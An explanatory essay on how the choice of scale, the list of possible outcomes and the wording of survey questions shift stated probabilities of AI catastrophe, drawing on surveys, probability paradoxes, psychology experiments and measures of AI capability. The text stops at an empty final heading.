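# How the choice of parameters shapes probabilities of AI catastrophe

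## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe is, and why the scale matters

A stated probability of AI catastrophe is a person's or computer model's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. In conversation, people usually call this probability P(doom). Many surveys define catastrophe differently. Researchers, executives, professional forecasters and members of the public have given estimates from well under 1% to over 90%.

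There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability. Anyone who estimates one has to picture an unfamiliar future, which means deciding which quantities matter, what scale to measure them on, and which cases to distinguish. Such a choice is called a parameterization. Two people who know equally little about the future can arrive at very different probabilities because one thinks in years and the other in rates of growth, or because one divides the future into two cases and the other into ten.

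### How far apart the numbers are

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week exercise with 22 participants, which it published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), and eleven were "concerned" experts. At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%, a gap that Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, puts at 250 times. After weeks of reading and argument, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

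The Forecasting Research Institute counted either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" as an existential catastrophe. In such a collapse, world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the human population below one million, for at least a million years, starting before 2100. A world in which AI systems hold all the power while a billion people live comfortably, with no say in anything, would not meet this definition, although it would count as a permanent loss of human control. When the institute asked instead about the next thousand years, and added outcomes such as a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's 40%, whereas their medians for existential catastrophe had differed by two orders of magnitude.

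Newer figures come from different people answering different questions. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability for human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They also cite the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the researchers' question word for word to 241 language models, the systems behind chatbots. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the answers of a standing expert panel from May and June 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes a public post from September 2026 by the head of alignment science at Anthropic, a leading AI company.

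| Who answered | Event | By when | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | median 0.38% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | median 3% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or similar disempowerment | no date | median 5%, mean 16.2% | Grace and colleagues |
| Expert panel, 2026, assuming slow AI progress to 2030 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | median 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
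| Expert panel, 2026, assuming rapid AI progress to 2030 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | median 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science, 2026 | AI kills all humans | within ten years | over 10% | Shendruk |
| 241 language models, 2026 | extinction or similar disempowerment | no date | median 10% | Kauk |

The audience at a public event on existential risk at Harvard University gave far higher answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer before the event, to a question adapted from the researchers' survey, was in the 40% to 60% band, though people who attend such an event are not a random sample. Some individuals give more extreme estimates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, puts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy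 at 99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at effectively zero. A list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts them at 99.9% and below 0.01%. Yampolskiy's two figures differ by less than one percentage point, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe is one in a hundred under the first and one in a thousand under the second.

Much of this spread doesn't reflect disagreement. Broadening the event or extending the deadline can only raise a probability, so one person could consistently hold several of the numbers in the table. People who repeat these numbers tend to drop or change the conditions attached to them. Lohn at one point describes the concerned group's 25% as a probability of extinction, though it also covered collapse, and Shendruk restates the Anthropic researcher's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which shortens the period by about six years.

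But answers still vary widely when everyone is asked the same question. The skeptics and the concerned group still disagreed when they used the same definition and date. The 1,321 researchers all answered the same wording, and Kauk finds that the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The language models' answers were much closer together (3.5% to 15.8% on the same measure), but Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys, so their agreement adds little independent evidence about the risk.

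### Credences, priors and deep uncertainty

Shendruk objects that the Anthropic figure sounds scientific but is based on no data. The figure is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, rather than a measured frequency. Someone with a credence of 25% in a catastrophe expects it about as strongly as they expect to draw a spade from a well-shuffled pack.

A credence usually depends on a prior and on evidence. A prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before taking some body of evidence into account, so last year's conclusion can serve as this year's prior. People with different priors tend to reach similar credences when there is plenty of evidence, as they do about a coin after ten thousand tosses, but when there is little evidence, their credences stay close to their priors.

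Lohn uses a die to show how much a single probability can leave out. You have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. The chance of rolling a star is 1/3 if you go by the faces you have seen, 1/6 if you count only the star you know is there, and 4/6 if you count every face that could have one. The roll is random, but your uncertainty about the hidden faces comes from ignorance. Lohn argues that in questions about AI catastrophe, ignorance accounts for much more of the uncertainty than randomness does.

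In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation defined deep uncertainty as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the system works, the probability distributions for the model's main inputs, or how to value the possible outcomes.

AI meets all three conditions. Experts disagree about the model. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs clustered into two views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. These views differ on what kind of thing AI will be, so agreeing on the value of an input would not reconcile them. The inputs are also disputed, since there is no universally accepted probability distribution for how fast AI will improve. People's values differ too. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that not all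 its participants would consider it bad if AI displaced humans as the main force in the world. By contrast, as Pilditch (2024) points out in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, psychologists have often studied reasoning under uncertainty with urns and packs of cards, where the experimenter knows the correct probability.

### The principle of indifference

Someone with almost no evidence can still get a prior by using the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility when there is no known reason to favour one over another. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave this old rule its name in 1921, and warned in the same passage that it "may lead to paradoxical and even contradictory conclusions".

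The rule's appeal comes from dice and coins. Norton observes in *Problems for Probability* that with a fair coin we have a positive reason to assign equal probabilities, since the mechanics of the toss are the same for both sides. The rule doesn't require such a reason. It assigns equal probabilities wherever we have no reason to favour one outcome over another.

Keynes's example of the problem is a book that you have not seen. You have no more reason to expect its cover to be red than not red, so the probability that it is red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue. These three mutually exclusive colours then have a total probability of 3/2, which is impossible.

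Assigning equal probabilities only to the finest division of the possibilities solves this problem for two tossed coins. "One head" splits into head-then-tail and tail-then-head, which gives four equal cases instead of three. The method fails for the book because, as Norton explains, colours form a continuous spectrum, and any band of it can be divided into narrower bands without end. A person who wants equal probabilities over a continuous quantity has to give them to intervals of equal size, and the size of an interval depends on the scale.

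### The cube factory

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known illustration in 1989. A factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and you know nothing else about its output. What is the chance that the next cube has an edge shorter than 1 cm?

Edges run from 0 to 2 cm. If equal intervals of length get equal probability, the lower half of the range gets 1/2.

The same cubes can also be described by the area of a face, which runs from 0 to 4 cm². A cube has an edge under 1 cm exactly when its face is under 1 cm². Areas under 1 cm² make up a quarter of the range, so the answer on this scale is 1/4.

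Volume runs from 0 to 8 cm³, and the same cubes are the ones with a volume under 1 cm³. The answer is 1/8.

The three answers are based on the same knowledge of the same cubes. Each comes from a uniform prior, which gives equal probability to equal intervals, and they conflict because a prior that is uniform in length is not uniform in area or volume.

A formula makes the conflict exact. A probability density p(x) gives the concentration of probability around each value of x, so a narrow interval of width dx has probability p(x)dx. Let y be another way of measuring the same thing. The cubes in the interval are the same cubes on either scale, so their probability must be the same, and p(y)dy = p(x)dx. Dividing by dy, and ignoring the sign because a probability cannot be negative, gives the change-of-variables formula:

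p(y) = p(x) · |dx/dy|

In the factory example, x is the edge and y is the volume, so y = x³. A uniform prior on the edge has a density of 1/2 per centimetre. The formula turns it into a density on volume of 1/(6y^(2/3)), which falls from 1/6 per cubic centimetre at a volume of 1 to 1/24 at a volume of 8. Conversely, a uniform prior on volume becomes a density on the edge of 3x²/8. This density starts at zero and rises steeply, and under it the probability of an edge below 1 cm is 1/8, as before.

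The factor |dx/dy| measures how much one scale stretches relative to the other. It is constant between centimetres and inches, so a flat prior stays flat, but it varies between a cube's edge length and its volume. As the edge grows from 0 to 2 cm, the first centimetre covers 1 cm³ of volume and the second covers the remaining 7. If each centimetre gets half the probability, the second half is spread over seven times as much volume. Its density per unit of volume is therefore lower, so a prior that is flat over edge length can't also be flat over volume.

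For cubes, length is perhaps the basic quantity, with area and volume following from it. Norton returns to the coloured book with two quantities, neither of which is more basic: the wavelength and frequency of light. Each is inversely proportional to the other, and physicists use both. Visible light spans wavelengths of roughly 400 to 700 nanometres. A uniform prior on wavelength gives 1/3 each to the band from 400 to 500 and the band from 600 to 700. In frequency, the first band is 150 terahertz wide and the second only 70, out of a total of 320, so a uniform prior on frequency gives them about 47% and 22%.

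In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel states that the principle yields no probabilities on a continuous range until someone supplies a measure, a rule for how large each set of possibilities is. A distribution is uniform only relative to such a measure. Shackel's example is a problem Joseph Bertrand published in the 1880s, about the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of the equilateral triangle inside it. Three reasonable ways of picking the chord give 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4. Shackel adds that with enough freedom in choosing the measure, one could probably get any answer between 0 and 1. Several authors have proposed rules for choosing the right scale, but Shackel argues that the attempts to solve Bertrand's problem fail.

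### What three common scales do

Many quantities in arguments about AI are positive and uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Three scales are common for such a quantity x: x itself, its logarithm, and its inverse 1/x. If x is a duration, 1/x is a speed. A uniform prior on log x, called a log-uniform prior, gives equal probability to equal ratios, so x is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100.

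Suppose all anyone knows is that x lies between 1 and 1,000.

| Uniform prior on | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 | Median of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.9% | 9.0% | 90.1% | about 500 |
| log x | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | about 32 |
| 1/x | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% | about 2 |

If x lies between 1 and 1,000, a uniform prior on x puts about 90% of its weight on values above 100, while a uniform prior on 1/x puts about 90% on values of x below 10. The log-uniform prior sits between them. The density on x is constant for the uniform prior on x, proportional to 1/x for the log-uniform prior, and proportional to 1/x² for the uniform prior on 1/x.

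Suppose catastrophe occurs if and only if x exceeds 100. The stated probability is then 90%, 33% or 0.9%, depending on the scale, even though the person stating it knows the same amount about x in each case. An unstated choice of scale thus changes the probability by a factor of up to 100. If small values of x were the dangerous ones, the scale that gives the highest probability here would give the lowest, and vice versa.

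The limits of the range matter as well. A uniform prior on x needs a ceiling, one on 1/x needs a floor above zero, and one on log x needs both, because otherwise the probability cannot add up to 1. These limits are often guesses too. With a floor of 1, raising the ceiling from 1,000 to 10,000 moves the probability that x exceeds 100 from 90% to 99% if the prior is uniform on x, from 33% to 50% if it is uniform on log x, and from 0.90% to 0.99% if it is uniform on 1/x. The log-uniform prior is the most sensitive to the ceiling in this example, even though it looks like the cautious compromise.

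### Scale, cases and quantities

The choice of scale for a single quantity is easy to confuse with two other choices that can also move the answer.

A partition divides the possibilities into exclusive cases that together cover everything, and the number of cases affects the probabilities even when nothing is continuous. In Lohn's die example, if each hidden face is equally likely to be a star or a blank, the chance of rolling a star is 5/12, which is 1/6 from the known star plus half of the 3/6 that the hidden faces make up. If a hidden face might also carry a circle, and the probability is split evenly three ways, the chance drops to 1/3. The drop comes entirely from adding a case to the list, since nobody has found a circle.

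The probability also depends on which quantities the model contains. Suppose van Fraassen's factory makes rectangular blocks instead of cubes, with length, width and height each independent and uniform between 0 and 2 cm. The chance of a volume under 1 cm³ is then about 66%, compared with 50% for cubes with a uniform edge. Each prior is still flat on the same scale, but there are now three of them, and one short side is often enough to make a block small. Someone estimating the chance of AI catastrophe similarly has to choose between asking a single question, such as whether people will keep control, and splitting it into how soon AI far surpasses humans, how often it acquires dangerous goals and how well society responds.

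### Priors that nobody announces

Few forecasters state a uniform prior on any scale. In the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, the skeptics spent a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31, and they defended their numbers with arguments about the world, such as how slowly it usually changes or what happened to other large mammals once humans arrived. None of them reached 0.1% or 25% by declaring indifference over a parameter. The cube factory shows how far the choice of description can move an answer when there is no other information. How far it has moved people's actual forecasts is a separate, empirical question. That question is harder to answer because the choice can enter unstated, through the wording of a survey, the units in which a field reports its results, or the habit of calling something fifty-fifty when one has no idea.

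There is some direct evidence that the scale on which people answer affects the probabilities they state. Grace and colleagues cite a result from the institute's earlier tournament research, in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when it included example odds of rare events. One plausible explanation is that people asked only for a percentage tend to answer in whole numbers, while people shown a list of one-in-a-million events tend to think in ratios. The effect is larger than that of any change of prior in the table above.

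These were members of the public, however, and Grace and colleagues suspect that AI researchers are less easily swayed because of their quantitative training. They also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, the opposite of what we would expect if practice with rare events simply lowered their estimates. The experiment varied the form of the question, so it leaves open whether picturing the future in years or in doublings has a comparable effect, which can only be checked one quantity at a time.

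## How the list of possible outcomes sets the answer

The most direct way to apply the principle of indifference to AI catastrophe is to list the possible outcomes and give each the same probability. A list of two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, gives 50%. If k of the N outcomes on the list are catastrophes, the probability of catastrophe is k/N, and whoever writes the list chooses both numbers. If they split "no catastrophe" into a golden age, modest progress, stagnation and slow decline, catastrophe becomes one outcome in five, or 20%. If they instead split catastrophe into extinction by an engineered disease, extinction by other means, and permanent AI rule over living people, three of the four outcomes are catastrophes, and the probability is 75%.

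### The fifty-fifty argument

The blogger Scott Alexander states the rule behind the 50% answer in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). He writes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", a nonsense question that gives nobody a reason to favour yes over no. Alexander's own estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone was 33%, and he thinks anyone who departs from 50% should give a specific argument rather than just appeal to general uncertainty. He is criticising what he calls the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to conclude that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen.

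The essay is a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. In the passages Alexander quotes, Cowen argues that nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels foresaw where they would lead, and that extinction from AI is a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine". Alexander makes three guesses at what Cowen means. One is that there are a hundred possible futures and extinction is one of them, so its probability is 1%. Alexander responds with the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might want to study us, convert us, buy uranium or settle on Venus, and with dozens more such scenarios on the list, "the aliens kill all humans" is only one entry. Someone who listed more scenarios could get its probability below 0.5%. Alexander says this method fails because the scenarios are neither equally specific nor equally likely.

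The same objection applies to the list with two cases, because "no catastrophe" and "catastrophe" are not equally specific either, and nobody has shown that they are equally likely. We also know more about AI than about bloxors. We know that extinction requires every person to die, that the companies building AI would like to avoid it, and that they don't yet have reliable methods for controlling systems much more capable than people. Some of these facts raise the probability and others lower it, but a person who knows them no longer has the ignorance that Alexander's rule describes.

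The rule also has the same problem as Keynes's coloured book. If extinction, survival without control and survival with control each get 50%, the probabilities add up to 150%. To avoid this, a person has to treat one list of outcomes as the right one. *How Many Alternatives?*, a paper on this assumption, points out that in practical prediction and diagnosis the list of possible events is often disputed or incomplete.

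*The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* makes a different objection, that uncertainty is not evidence. If you say 50% because you know nothing, the true value could still be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and any calculation that uses the 50% will be wrong by the same factor. People who think of probabilities as degrees of belief can answer that a one-off event has no true probability. That seems partly right, but it doesn't make the calculation reliable, because a different list of possible outcomes would have put a different number into it.

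### Counting the survivors

Suppose we ask how many people will be alive after very powerful AI arrives, and treat every number from zero to N as equally probable. Extinction is then one of N + 1 cases. Its probability is about 1 in 8 billion if N is 8 billion, roughly today's population, and far smaller if N is the population of a future intergalactic civilisation. The person who made this argument, in an online exchange about AI risk, called it a bad one and used it to show how much a uniform prior depends on the choice of cases. In the same person's second version, each individual has a 50% chance of survival, so about half of humanity lives and extinction is again practically impossible.

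The second version depends on an assumption about how one person's survival relates to another's. The table shows three possibilities for a population of 8 billion, in each of which any given person has a 50% chance of survival.

| Assumption | Chance that a given person survives | Chance that nobody survives |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's survival is independent of everyone else's | 50% | 1 in 2^(8 billion) |
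| Every number of survivors is equally probable | 50% | about 1 in 8 billion |
| Either everyone survives or nobody does | 50% | 50% |

Under independence, the number of survivors is almost certain to be within a few hundred thousand of 4 billion, which is a remarkably precise forecast for someone who claims to know nothing. The middle row allows for some shared fate. Let p be a survival chance that is the same for everyone but unknown, and give p a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The probability of exactly k survivors is then

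∫₀¹ C(N,k) · pᵏ · (1−p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ dp = 1/(N+1)

where C(N,k) is the number of ways of picking k people out of N. The result is the same for every k, so a uniform prior on the shared chance is also a uniform prior on the number of survivors. In the bottom row, p can only be 0 or 1.

Choosing between the rows requires a claim about causes, which indifference was supposed to avoid. In the exchange, the other party replied that an AI that leaves a random half of humanity alive makes little sense, and that major forces have wiped out whole species before, though scattered survivors are also plausible. This is a reason to put more weight near zero and near N than the middle row does.

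The probability also depends on the scale used for the number of survivors. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of collapse includes a population below one million. The chance of ending below that threshold is 1 in 8,000 with a uniform prior on the number of survivors up to 8 billion, but about 61% with a log-uniform prior from 1 to 8 billion. Zero has no logarithm, so anyone using the logarithmic scale has to choose the probability of extinction separately. Neither prior covers a world in which billions of people live under permanent AI rule.

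### Counting arrangements of matter

Assigning equal probability to every arrangement of matter leads to the opposite conclusion. If a living person consisted of just 1,000 parts, each with one right state and one wrong state, a random arrangement would get them all right with probability 1 in 2^1000, or about 1 in 10^301. A real body needs far more than 1,000 things to be right. On this assumption, if powerful AI will rearrange the matter around us, survival is practically impossible.

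A uniform prior over arrangements of matter would have ruled out the people who exist now, because almost no arrangements contain people. It would also rule out the AI, because working computers are vanishingly rare too. Physicists do assign equal probabilities to microscopic arrangements when describing an isolated system that has had time to settle into equilibrium, such as gas in a sealed box, but nobody builds anything in such a system. In a more serious version of the argument, the AI chooses the arrangement that suits its goals. The probability of catastrophe then depends on which goals the AI is likely to have, which is part of the question of how difficult alignment is.

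### How a list pulls people's answers

Psychologists have found that people unintentionally skew their probability estimates towards an even split. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), propose that people start from an "ignorance prior" of 1/N for each of N cases and then adjust too little for what they know. The estimates therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided into cases, an effect called partition dependence.

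Fox, David Bardolet and Daniel Lieb describe the experiments in a chapter of Zwick and Rapoport's *Experimental Business Research* (2005). In one, members of the Decision Analysis Society, which studies how to make good decisions, forecast the size of their society in five years. Half saw four ranges up to 1,000 members and one above that, while the other half saw one range up to 1,000 and four above. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

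In another experiment, business students who had studied probability forecast where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year. Each student saw the values up to 4,000 as one of four ranges for one index and as three of four ranges for the other, and which index was divided which way varied between students. The students' median rating of their own knowledge of the Jakarta index was 0 out of 10. Their median probability that it would close at 4,000 or below was 25% when those values formed one range and 75% when they formed three, exactly what an equal division among the four ranges would give. They knew the NASDAQ index better, with a median rating of 7, and their median probabilities for it were 25% and 50%.

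A simple formula makes these results comparable. Suppose a person's answer is a weighted average of the even split and the probability that their knowledge alone would support:

answer = w · (k/N) + (1 − w) · e

Here w is the weight on the even split and e is the probability based on knowledge. Two lists give two equations, which is enough to solve for w.

| Forecast | Even split under the two lists | Median answers | Implied w |
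|---|---|---|---|
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 20%, 80% | 12%, 27% | 25% |
| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25%, 75% | 25%, 75% | 100% |
| NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 25%, 75% | 25%, 50% | 50% |

Two data points can't show whether a weighted average is the right model, so the weights are only a rough guide. Suppose someone's knowledge would support a 5% chance of AI catastrophe, and they give the even split a weight of 25%, as the decision analysts did. They would answer about 16% if offered two outcomes, and about 6% if offered ten, with catastrophe as one of them.

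The formula also limits how strong the pull towards 50% can be for people who give low numbers. The median skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise gave a 0.10% chance of existential catastrophe. If that person had the two cases "yes" and "no" in mind, w was at most 0.2%, so there was almost no pull. For the concerned group's 25%, w could be as high as 50%, so the pull may have been strong, but we can't tell from the number alone whether it was.

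The wording of a question can imply a list of outcomes without stating it. In a 2003 experiment by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, students who judged the chance that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week gave a median of 30%. Students who judged the chance that the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday gave 15%, close to 1/7. The event is the same, but the first wording suggests two cases (Sunday is the hottest day or it isn't) and the second suggests seven, one for each day.

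Ding and Feldman repeated several of these experiments with 603 Americans recruited online for *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (2025). The weather question again produced a gap, though a smaller one, with medians of 23.75% and 15%. A question about a job applicant produced medians of 70% and 50%, even though participants had read that the company would hire only 10 of its 100 applicants. But they found no reliable effect for a question about which of 30 stocks would rise most, and none when people chose between a certain $10 and a bet on such a stock. The effect seems to be real but to vary between questions, and it may influence people's choices less than the probabilities they report.

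Other ways of asking for probabilities don't necessarily remove partition dependence. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave a lower and an upper probability, and both bounds still shifted with the partition. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, describes a 2013 study of prediction markets, where traders bet on future events. The study found that market prices also lean towards an even split.

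### Spelling out one side

The number of cases is one influence, and the amount of detail in each is another. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as against B is

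P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

When someone "unpacks" a description by naming the particular ways it could come true, its support usually grows. Suppose "catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" has a support of 4, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 20%. If someone unpacks catastrophe into extinction and permanent loss of control, each with a support of 0.8, that probability rises to 29%. If they instead describe the good futures in detail, raising the support for "no catastrophe" from 4 to 6, the probability of catastrophe falls to 14%.

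Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, using the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", to which they gave 50% on average. The other half had a list that named three more diagnoses, and they gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, fell from 31% to 16%.

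In a second test, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a man with a heart attack, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, yet the average estimates added up to 164%. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 medical students to estimate either the same patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay or his chance of dying during it, the two averages added up to 99%. So people neglect the alternatives that nobody has named, rather than simply exaggerating the probability of whatever they are asked about.

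People often estimate AI dangers separately (an engineered disease, a war, a takeover) and then add them up. Support theory suggests that the sum may be too high even if each number seems modest. It also helps explain Cowen's remark, quoted by Alexander, that destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything fits together, so people who talk about AI risk for longer become more pessimistic. Support theory predicts that pattern if they mostly discuss ways to die, and the opposite if they mostly discuss ways to cope. It doesn't establish which probability is correct, because the longer discussion may have turned up real dangers that people had overlooked.

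Unpacking an event can also make it seem less likely. In six studies, Redden and Frederick (*Unpacking Unpacking*, 2011) found that this often happened, especially when people already had the details in mind, because a long description is harder to take in. An AI researcher who has heard the scenarios many times might therefore react differently from a newcomer.

### Wording and format in surveys about AI

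It is often hard to tell whether two survey answers conflict or the questions were about different things. It helps to check whether one event includes the other, because the broader event can't be less probable than the narrower one.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's research, college graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5% when the institute asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it gave example odds and asked for a "1 in X" chance. These answers are inconsistent, because both questions were about the same event and date.

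Neither answer is very reliable. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which would put the chance of even natural extinction by 2100 at around 1 in 13,000, so 1 in 15 million looks far too low. The institute also changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Trained forecasters can evidently express tiny chances as percentages, since the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001% in the institute's 2022 tournament.

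In the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues gave different respondents different versions of the extinction question. Researchers asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similar disempowerment gave the median of 5% and mean of 16.2% reported earlier. Others were asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI. This event is narrower, since people could also cause extinction by deliberately using AI as a weapon, but the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. The two groups' answers were therefore inconsistent with each other, in the direction that support theory predicts when a question names a cause. The doubling of the median probably overstates the effect, because people favour round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The means differ by only about three points. A third version added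 a limit of 100 years and got a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%, which is consistent with the first.

The same survey had a question with five outcomes, and Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a page on a betting site, reproduces its wording. Respondents were to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". An even split would put 20% on the worst outcome, and the researchers' median was 5%. A consistent person could answer this question and the extinction question quite differently, because this one takes for granted that the machines will exist and gives extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Nobody in the survey saw a list with more good outcomes or more bad ones,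 so the results don't show how much the choice of these five affected the answers.

The widest gap in the survey is between two dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the corresponding year for every occupation was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the meaning of the words can't easily explain a gap of 69 years. The order of the questions may have contributed. Before respondents gave a date for all occupations, they considered several individual ones, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. They therefore probably had different cases in mind from respondents who had only read the phrase "every task".

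## The capability level that AI reaches

Many arguments for AI catastrophe depend on a threshold of capability above which people may no longer be able to correct an AI system or switch it off. Estimating the chance that AI crosses this threshold requires probabilities for how capable it will become, and therefore a scale for measuring capability.

No scale stands out as the right one. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) concludes that AI has no interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Most measures of AI have the same limitation. They rank models fairly well but don't reliably measure the size of the gaps between them, which a uniform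 prior also depends on.

### Training compute and the biological anchors

Forecasters have often measured capability by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute has a definite unit and a true zero, and forecasters nearly always use its logarithm because it varies so widely.

The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, usually called the biological anchors report. Cotra asked how many operations it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train an AI that would transform the world as the industrial revolution did. She had no direct evidence, so she took reference points, or anchors, from biology. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, about 10^24 operations. The highest was all the computation that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about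 10^41. She spread probability over several orders of magnitude around each anchor and weighted the anchors. She gave 5% of the weight to the lowest, 10% to the highest, and most of the rest to estimates for training a neural network comparable to the brain.

Using orders of magnitude greatly changed the probabilities. A uniform prior on the raw number of operations, from 10^24 to 10^41, would put 90% of the probability above 10^40 and about one part in 10^15 below 10^26. A log-uniform prior over the same range puts 12% below 10^26.

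Cotra added assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithms, and her median date for such an AI was around 2050. Two years later she moved it to 2040. Since then, raw compute has become a weaker guide to capability. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that many used far fewer. His post was reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心.

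This doesn't refute Cotra's distribution, because she counted operations at 2020 efficiency, and an operation now achieves much more. However, she expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, while later estimates put the halving time at under a year.

Effective compute adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms. If a new method matches an old one with a tenth of the operations, then 10^26 operations with the new method count as 10^27. But judging whether the methods match requires another measure of capability, and a method that saves a factor of ten on one test may save only a factor of three on another.

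### Benchmark scores and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is the share it gets right. How much a given gain in score matters can depend on the task. Lewis suggests that for an autopilot only the last fraction of a percent might matter, whereas an AI that made scientific breakthroughs even occasionally could be transformative. The research group Epoch AI combines about 50 benchmarks into one index, much as psychologists combine tests into an IQ score, but the gaps between models on that index depend on the curve Epoch assumes to convert scores into ability.

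*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability in hours. METR records how long skilled professionals take on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses that time as the task's length. It then fits a curve to an AI model's success rate at tasks of different lengths. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since AI models usually finish several times faster than people.

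In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These figures apply to tasks with clear criteria for success. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

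Measuring AI capability in hours or minutes gives strange results. Lewis compares two successive Claude models, Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, with one of 719. In minutes, the increase was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it was only 1.3 doublings. Lewis leans towards using doublings because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them, though he calls the choice a matter of taste.

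Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly changes with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

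### An invented example

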